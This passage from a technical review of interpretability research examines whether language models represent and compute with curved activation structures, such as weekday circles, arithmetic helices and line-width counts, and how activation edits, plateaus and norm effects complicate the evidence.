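| A, $(0,1,1,0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
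| B, either one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, $(0,0,1,0)$ after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, $(0,0,1,1)$ after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A, as intended. But in the fourth row, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is never active on natural activations. Unit 3 subtracts the fourth coordinate, so it becomes active when the edit makes that coordinate negative, which never happens naturally. The edit's success is therefore misleading about how the network recognises class A.

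A straight edit can activate hidden pathways in unrelated parts of the network, which can make it fail even if the concept is linear, or succeed even if it isn't. Whether the edit breaks later computation is therefore weaker evidence about the concept's shape.

An edit may also change behaviour only in some contexts, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They add a context value to the network and a layer that can also choose a class C. After the edit in the fourth row, the network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. With a natural class A activation, the same network answers C only when the context value exceeds 1.25. Testing the edit in a single context could easily miss this difference.

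### Training edits to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for DAS. While it searches for a subspace, an extra penalty pulls each edited activation $\hat h$ towards $h_{\text{CL}}$, the average of natural activations that have the intended values:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CL}}=\tfrac12\lVert \hat h-h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{\text{CL}}).$$

In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing the accuracy of the swaps. Another experiment used a small network trained on artificial data with ten classes, and searched for subspaces using only a version of the penalty restricted to the dimensions that carry the variables. Divergence along those dimensions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Subspaces found with the penalty also worked better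 on classes left out of the search.

They acknowledge that reducing divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general way to identify harmful cases. The penalty's target can itself be unnatural. In the small network above, the two class A activations average to $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which gives a total of zero, so the network doesn't classify that average as A.

For weekdays, the target for "Wednesday" would be Wednesday's centroid. This seems safe because patches at the centroids generally work, but the penalty provides no target for a point between two days. Grant and colleagues also discuss another safeguard, which moves the edited activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of the natural activations, the set of all their weighted averages. The hull of the seven weekday centroids includes the inside of the ring, so it already contains the straight path from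 Monday to Thursday, and this projection would leave the path unchanged.

### Plateaus around natural activations

Large edits can cause sudden changes in the output even where nobody suspects a curve. Janiak and colleagues ran a model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". After the first layer, they replaced the final activation with 50 points along the straight line between its two natural values, $A$ and $B$. They then measured how far the last layer's activation had moved:

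$$d(\alpha)=\lVert F(A)-F(A+\alpha(B-A))\rVert .$$

Here $F$ is the computation from the edited layer to the last, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. For dissimilar prompts, $d$ hardly changed when $\alpha$ was near 0 or 1 and rose sharply in between. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus. For similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", $d$ rose almost steadily. Janiak and colleagues interpret this as a sign that both activations lie in the same stable region.

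They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from books, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, and almost absent in models with random weights. They report similar results for several other model families, including Llama, but not for Gemma.

Plateaus could also explain why a straight weekday edit stays at Monday and then jumps to Thursday. This explanation fits the edits by Wurgaft and colleagues less well, because they were made late in the network.

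Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, describe plateaus around activations that the model produced, but none around random points drawn from the same overall distribution. They suggest that the model may be correcting small errors caused by interference between features. If an edit puts the activation in an unusual place, the model might no longer correct these errors, whatever the shape of the concept. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a small push off the ring may stay on a plateau and do nothing, even if the model uses the ring.

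Pushes of equal size can have different effects depending on their direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests the theory that a model that computes with overlapping features should treat feature directions differently from generic ones. It found that activations are less robust along candidate feature directions than along mixtures of them. If an off-ring edit does more damage than a random one, the reason may therefore be that it changed another feature.

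If unusual activations cause damage in general, making them more natural should help, even without a concept curve. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) supports this prediction. It trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic samples, on a language model's activations. After an ordinary straight edit, the method adds some noise to the activation and uses the diffusion model to remove it. This improved the trade-off between expressing the concept and writing fluently in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The correction moves activations towards the natural region as a whole, so its success isn't evidence for any particular curve.

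### The norm of the activation

An edit that leaves a curve often also changes the activation's norm. The norm could affect the output by itself, since a push of fixed size turns a short vector further than a long one. Shinkle and Heimersheim controlled for this when they studied plateaus by rotating from one activation to the other and adjusting the norm evenly, so that it never became unusually small at the point of the edit. The plateaus remained, and they also appeared in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, the operation that rescales activations before each block. In the ordinary model, however, the norm in later layers dipped near the jumps, so it may still contribute to them.

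Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the norm from the direction. For an activation $x$ with norm $r$, let $s$ be a unit vector for a concept and $v$ the direction of the part of $x$ that is perpendicular to $s$. They replaced $x$ with

$$y=\beta\,r\left(\gamma s+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v\right).$$

The concept score $\gamma$ is the cosine similarity between the edited activation and the concept direction, and $\beta$ scales the norm. The experiments covered seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets. Each edit was applied to every token at a layer three quarters of the way through the model.

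Linear probes identified the concepts about equally well with or without scaling every activation to the same norm, and probes given only the norm performed close to chance. But the norm strongly affected fluency. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of its value without steering. The last column gives the range of improvement on the concept tasks across the four norms, in percentage points.

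| Concept score $\gamma$ | Norm × 0.9 | Norm × 1.0 | Norm × 1.1 | Norm × 1.2 | Task improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 to 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 to 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 2.3 to 4.8 |

At a concept score of 0.7, perplexity varied more than threefold between edits that pointed in exactly the same direction. Edits that kept the original norm still did severe damage, and making the activation 20% longer reduced it. That increase is larger than the typical variation in norm at generated tokens, which is only 11% to 16% for five of the seven models. Moving further from the usual norm therefore made the output more fluent, which is hard to explain if damage simply grows with distance from natural activations.

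Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information besides the concept. The formula supports a simple version of this idea. At $\gamma=0.7$ and the original norm, the part of the activation perpendicular to the concept, which contains all the other information at that token, has length $0.71r$. If the activation was nearly perpendicular to the concept before the edit, this part has shrunk by about 29%. Scaling the norm by 1.2 raises its length to $0.86r$. Some of the damage may come from weakening this other information.

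In a further test, they kept the norm and the concept score fixed and rotated the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% when they rotated towards random directions, and by 32% to 43% when they rotated towards principal components. Natural activations vary most along the principal components, so moving in the more natural directions did more harm. The test used only a few directions of each type, but it shows that edits with the same norm and concept score can differ in their side effects. Gao and colleagues predict such differences when concepts are straight directions that overlap, even if no curve is involved.

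These results also complicate attempts to repair steering by restoring the norm. *A Coin Flip Per Token* combines that correction with a penalty on repetition, and attributes the gain in fluency to staying on the natural manifold. But a repetition penalty normally acts on the output probabilities, so it can improve the text without making the activation more natural. Aparin and Gaintseva write in a blog post that restoring the norm after ordinary linear steering made generation worse.

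On the weekday ring, the norm of the whole activation and the radius in the ring's plane are different quantities. Suppose the part of the activation outside the plane is three times as long as the ring's radius. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the radius has fallen by 78% but the norm by only 5%. Scaling the activation back to its original norm only moves the point from 0.22 to 0.23 radii from the centre, so it is still far from the ring.

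### Controls for an off-ring edit

A fair test would compare edits of equal length in different directions. Each edit in the table starts at Wednesday and is 0.87 ring radii long, the distance between neighbouring days on an evenly spaced ring. The last column is calculated for the linear read-out with $k=5$, not measured in a model.

| Direction of the edit | End point | Top day |
|---|---|---|
| To the next point on the ring | Thursday | Thursday, 76% |
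| Towards the centre | 0.13 radii from the centre | Wednesday, 25% |
| Away from the centre | 1.87 radii from the centre | Wednesday, 94% |
| Random, outside the ring's plane | Same position in the plane | Wednesday, 76% |

The inward edit makes the answer much less certain even though the read-out is linear, so comparing it only with an edit along the ring would wrongly support the curved-manifold hypothesis. The outward edit is more useful because it should also damage the answer if the later layers need a point on the ring, but should make the answer more confident if the read-out is linear. The random edits measure how much damage an edit of this length generally does. Because sensitivity varies with direction, the test should include many random edits and some in the directions of other known concepts.

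The edits should also end equally far from natural activations. Grant and colleagues describe several ways to measure this distance, such as fitting a flat patch to the nearest natural activations and measuring how far the edited activation lies from it. For weekdays, the natural activations should come from many ordinary sentences at the same layer and token, because almost any activation would look unusual compared with only seven centroids. The experimenter could then adjust the lengths of the edits until these distances match, but the lengths would no longer match, so the experiment needs one comparison with matched lengths and another with matched distances. A further edit should change only the activation's norm, by as much as the off-ring edit does.

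For each edit, the experimenter should record the probability of each of the seven days and the total probability of other words. They should measure general fluency separately, for example by perplexity on the text that follows. For a more specific check, they can ask about another fact in the same prompt, such as the traveller's name. If an edit to "Wednesday" also makes the model get the name wrong, the damage isn't specific to the day.

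Repeating the edits with different durations and wordings would help to detect dormant changes. To look for hidden pathways, one could check whether an edit activates MLP neurons that stay inactive in all unedited prompts about the target day. Suppose inward and outward edits both make the model get the day wrong, random edits equally far from natural activations do not, and the model still gets the name right and writes fluently. The flat linear read-out could not explain that pattern, and general damage would be an unlikely cause. The pattern would still fit the separate-states account, because the edits start at a known day and an off-ring edit could move the activation out of that day's state.

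## Whether the model computes with the curve

A model can store the day of the week on a circle without computing with the circle. To complete "Three days from Friday is", it could start at Friday's point and rotate three sevenths of a turn to reach Monday. But it could also read "Friday" from the circle, convert it to the number 5, add 3, and convert 8 back to "Monday". If an experimenter replaces Friday's point with Tuesday's, the answer changes to "Friday" either way, so this intervention can't show which method the model uses.

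A patch of this kind tests whether the curve carries the value, but not whether later layers compute by moving along the curve. To test that, researchers have to trace the value to the layer where the model combines it with the number of days, and determine how the model represents the result there.

### Adding numbers on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models add two numbers by rotating points around circles. Nanda and colleagues had found this method in small transformers trained on modular addition, and Zhong and colleagues named it the Clock algorithm. On a circle with period 10, each number's angle is 36° times the number, so 7 lies at 252° and 5 at 180°. Rotating 7's point by 5's angle gives 432°, a full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the units digit of 7 + 5 = 12. Circles with other periods give other information about the sum, such as whether it is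 even.

For GPT-J, they describe four steps:

1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. A small number of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$, with help from a few heads.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, again with a few heads, turn that helix into logits for the answer.

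The patches of fitted helices support the first step. To test the other steps, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation at the last token with a fitted one and measured how far this restored the right answer. At some layers, a helix for $a+b$ alone, which uses nine functions, did better than the first 27 principal components of the real activation. PCA is a fairly weak baseline here too, but the result is good evidence that the model represents the sum as a helix before it produces its answer.

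Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 mainly copied the helices for $a$ and $b$, five wrote the helix for $a+b$ to the logits, and four did some of each. The outputs of the MLPs from layer 14 to layer 18 matched the $a+b$ helix increasingly well and affected the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 onwards, the MLPs acted more directly on the logits. Neurons before layer 19 depended mainly on $a$ and $b$ separately, and later ones depended mainly on their sum.

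The helix for the sum therefore appears where the Clock algorithm predicts. The turning itself is harder to find. For angles $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$,

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b ,$$

so the network has to multiply coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses identities like this one, but they could not isolate the multiplication.

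Adding the vectors for 7 and 5 gives a vector at 216°, the angle for 6, which is half the sum, so the network would still have to double the angle. Some small networks trained on modular addition do work from this half angle, using what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm. The vector they start from usually lies off the circle, and for opposite numbers such as 2 and 7 it lies at the centre, so a network can compute with a circle using points that are not on it.

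In another rival explanation, Nikankin and colleagues claim that models do arithmetic with many separate heuristics, each in particular neurons. The two descriptions may overlap. A neuron that responds to every tenth sum looks like a heuristic on its own, but together with others it can form a circle. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept about 1% of GPT-J's neurons and fixed the rest at their averages, the model still solved 80% of the problems. When they replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real inputs. The waves therefore capture much, but not all, of what the neurons respond to.

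A model could also add numbers along the helix's straight axis. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the circles make the result more accurate. Their preliminary tests suggest that GPT-J would make many more mistakes with the axis alone, because positions on it are noisy. They found that the $a+b$ helix had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models they tested.

### Lining up two curves to find the end of a line

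The clearest description of an operation on a whole curve comes from a different task, breaking lines in text of fixed width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model receives tokens without being given the number of characters in each. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word fits. In one prompt, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit.

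Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisted curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe also predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so the probe alone would have suggested that the model represents the count along a single straight axis.

They tested the six-dimensional subspace with two edits. Setting the activation's coordinates there to zero made the model much worse at predicting the next token only when that token was a line break. The second edit, on the aluminium prompt, replaced the average for 42 characters with the average for another count $c$:

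$$h \leftarrow h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c .$$

Making this change in three early layers, even only within the six dimensions, altered whether the model started a new line. Like the patches for weekdays, these edits show that the subspace carries the value, but not how the model uses the curve's shape.

The evidence that the model computes with the curve comes from attention heads. To decide how strongly one token attends to another, a head multiplies each token's activation by a matrix and takes the dot product of the results. The activation at a line break represents the width of the line that just ended, and the activation at the current token represents the number of characters so far in the current line, both along curves. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and the best match is between equal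 values. After multiplication by the matrices of a head that Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head, the similarity rises to almost 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this structure.

An ideal circle shows why the shape matters. Let $p(\theta)$ be the point at angle $\theta$, and let $R_\delta$ be the matrix that turns the plane by $\delta$. For a count at $\theta_i$ and a width at $\theta_k$,

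$$\big(R_\delta\,p(\theta_i)\big)\cdot p(\theta_k) = \cos(\theta_k-\theta_i-\delta).$$

The result depends only on the difference between the two angles and is largest when that difference is $\delta$. One matrix can therefore detect when a few characters are left, at every line width. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a single axis would not allow this. The product of two positions on an axis keeps growing with both, so it does not peak when the line is almost full.

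A single boundary head is not precise enough to determine how many characters remain. The first one examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. Other heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and the heads' outputs add up to a new two-dimensional curve that represents the number of characters remaining. Removing or replacing this part of the activation also changed the model's line breaks.

The last step, determining whether the next word fits on the line, is simpler. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. In real text, a flat boundary between "fits" and "doesn't fit", drawn from average activations, ranked a randomly chosen line end above a randomly chosen other position about 91% of the time.

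The same turn works for every line width, which is strong evidence that a model's computation depends on how values lie along a curve. But the boundary head performs a matrix multiplication and a dot product, which the flat-subspace account allows. A separate perpendicular direction for each count would also work with a suitable matrix, though this would need about 150 dimensions instead of six. Gurnee and colleagues describe the count in two equivalent ways, as a position on a curve and as the activity of ten features that each respond to a range of counts. They prefer the curve here because it makes the computation simpler to describe.

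They also disrupted the count by changing the text. The symbols "@@" mark positions in listings of code changes, and some of the counting heads attend to them. Inserting them into the aluminium prompt without changing the length of the line drew those heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Among 180 insertions of two characters, those that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to disrupt the prediction more. This supports the explanation of how the model counts, but it does not test the turn in the boundary heads.

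### Months go through ordinary addition

For questions about months, the evidence suggests that the model doesn't find the answer by rotating around a circle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP in layer 18 combines the starting month and the number of months to add at the last token. If the model rotates around a circle of months, "two months after January" and "three months after December" should have the same representation immediately after this MLP, because both lead to March. If it adds ordinary numbers, the first should be represented as 3 and the second as 15.

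Feucht and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between month questions and plain sums. They used distributed alignment search to find the subspace that carries the answer in each task, then combined the two subspaces. Copying those coordinates from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum should produce 14 if the model has computed 6 + 8. The swap gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The swap never made a month more probable. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15, both of which give March, also led to different numbers.

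Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra 100 appears because calendar questions never require the model to represent hundreds. When the model had answered the month question wrongly, the swap still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October", for example, the swap gave 30. In these cases the model had added correctly but then converted the sum to the wrong month.

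In the reverse swap, inserting the representation from "6+8=" into any month question should make the model answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, at least 40% of such swaps gave the predicted answer, and for months the success rate was close to the model's ordinary accuracy. The researchers trained each subspace on its own task, so the training could not have taught the swap to convert between numbers and months. This makes the result more convincing than a successful swap within one task.

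They also looked for the circle of answers, using probes like those of Engels and colleagues. At the last token, they could not find it reliably until layers 22 to 25, even though the answer is present after layer 18. They searched only the top five principal components, so they could have missed a circle in lower-variance directions. The swaps avoid this limitation because they show directly that the model still distinguishes 3 from 15.

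### Twenty-eight neurons and several decimal circles

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP. They measured the model's accuracy with only these neurons active in the MLP, and with only these neurons set to zero. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Unedited | Only the 28 neurons active | The 28 neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 days | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 |
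| Months, adding 1 to 12 months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 |
| Hours, adding 1 to 24 hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 |
| Plain sums | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 |

The neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 as the sum increases. Each group writes into the plane of a circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons' outputs in each plane add up to a vector that points roughly towards 22. Zeroing just the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours, as expected if those neurons supply the model with information about whether the sum is odd or even.

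The model therefore seems to compute with the circles of decimal numbers rather than the circle of months. Llama's MLP, unlike GPT-J's, multiplies two inputs for each neuron. In hour questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one input mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the number of hours to add. One of them responds to starting hours that are multiples of five and to additions of 1, 6, 11 and so on. Feucht and colleagues think this arrangement lets the model combine the two numbers by multiplication, as the trigonometric formula for adding angles requires.

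The steering of month questions described earlier, which worked on average but not on every prompt, went along these decimal circles. Feucht and colleagues found the circles with probes trained only on plain sums, and steered weekday and hour questions in the same way. For a target sum $n'$ and a circle of period $T$, they moved the activation to

$$\alpha r\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T}\right),$$

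where $r$ is the activation's original distance from the centre. They used periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, and added 20 and 50 for months and hours. They had to set $\alpha$ to 10, which put the activation ten times as far out as before, well away from the natural circle. The success shows that the angle matters, since it sets the answer even at that distance. The need for such a strong push suggests that the rest of the activation also influences the answer, and Feucht and colleagues draw much the same conclusion.

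For weekdays, at least, these circles can't determine the answer by themselves. The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 all repeat every ten, so they give the same position to two sums that differ by ten, even though those sums stand for weekdays three days apart. Another part of the activation has to supply the tens digit. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably left out some neurons with longer periods.

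The weekday results are also harder to interpret than the month results. Swaps from weekday questions into plain sums gave answers four higher than expected if Monday is 1, as though Monday were 5. Steering, however, worked best with Saturday as 0. The two numberings are compatible if only the units digit matters, because Saturday is 10 when Monday is 5. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this numbering, though the neurons are clearly important for weekday questions.

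Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes also suggest that it does not add months by moving around a circle. On a circle, passing from December to January should be no harder than passing from May to June. But the accuracy figures imply that, for additions of one to twelve months, the model correctly answered all 66 questions that stayed within the year and only about two thirds of the 78 that ran past December. This evidence is weaker than the swaps. Llama 3 8B made almost no mistakes on the month questions that Engels and colleagues used, so the difficulty does not affect every model and prompt.

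Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model turns 14 into February. The model performs poorly on the same arithmetic in explicit form, such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", so it may use a mechanism specific to months. Later layers may wrap the number line around the circle of months, in which case the model would still use the circle, but only after the addition.

### What the weekday circle does

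Engels and colleagues concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles of weekdays and months for modular addition. They patched the circle at the token for the starting day, before the model had added anything. Their result shows that later layers take the day from that circle, but not how those layers then do the addition. It therefore need not contradict the findings about ordinary addition, which came from editing a different part of the computation.

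Feucht and colleagues found the same kind of circle at the starting day's token in Llama-3.1-8B. Their patches suggest that the model copies the number of days to the last token around layer 15 and the starting day around layer 18, where it computes the sum. A circle of days appears at the last token only several layers later. Wurgaft and colleagues steered around the weekday ring in this model at layer 28, so they changed an answer the model had already computed. The experiments by Engels and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues therefore concern the circles before and after the addition, and neither set shows how the model adds.

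The models also differ. Feucht and colleagues warn that their explanation may not hold outside Llama-3.1-8B, so Mistral could still add days by turning the circle. It would help to take the answer's coordinates from "four days from Saturday" in Mistral and copy them into a plain sum, just after the model combines the two values. With Monday as 1, ordinary addition predicts 10, while turning the weekday circle would leave only "Wednesday". The numbering might be shifted, as it is in Llama, so a more reliable sign of ordinary addition would be that "two days from Monday", which also gives Wednesday, leads to a different number.

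### Training a model towards a curve

If a model computes with a curve, making the curve more regular should improve the model's answers. Todd and colleagues tested this by training instead of editing. Training on decimal circles doubled Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on month questions. They also ran a second experiment on line breaks, with a helix as the target.

The model turned out to have a curve for the character count similar to the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At layer 5, three principal components captured 96.8% of the variation between the average activations for different counts. Removing those three directions made line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random directions had little effect. The target position for a count $v$ was

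$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi v}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi v}{T},\ \tfrac{v}{T}\right),$$

turned and scaled to match the model's existing curve. The training pulled the average activation for each count towards its target and controlled how widely individual activations scattered around the average. It used lines of up to 150 characters, and the test used lines of up to 300.

The table compares this with ordinary training on the correct line breaks. The error is the average number of characters between the model's first predicted line break and the correct position. The helix fit is the share of the variation in activations that an ideal helix explains.

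| Model | Error in characters | Helix fit ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on correct line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained towards the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training towards the helix nearly halved the error, and when the model had seen at least five earlier lines, its error was within 0.4 characters of the error after ordinary training. This supports the view that the count on the helix matters for line breaks. However, ordinary training reduced the overall error more while barely changing the helix, so most of its benefit must have come from other changes.

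Patching supports the same conclusion. When Todd and colleagues copied the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original one, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying a different low-dimensional part of the activation recovered much of the improvement, as it had in the experiment on months. Training towards a curve is therefore a less specific test than an edit confined to the curve.

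The target also gives the model information besides the shape. Pulling an activation towards the position for 42 characters requires the correct count, and the month training likewise uses the correct starting month and number of months to add. The model may improve because it learns to represent these values more accurately, whatever shape they are arranged in.

In their main text, Todd and colleagues compare the helix with ordinary training but not with a deliberately wrong shape. One control would place the counts along the same helix in a scrambled order, and another would give each count an unrelated position in a larger subspace. Both would provide the same labels as the ordered helix, so if they reduced the error as much, the improvement would come from the labels and not from the curve.
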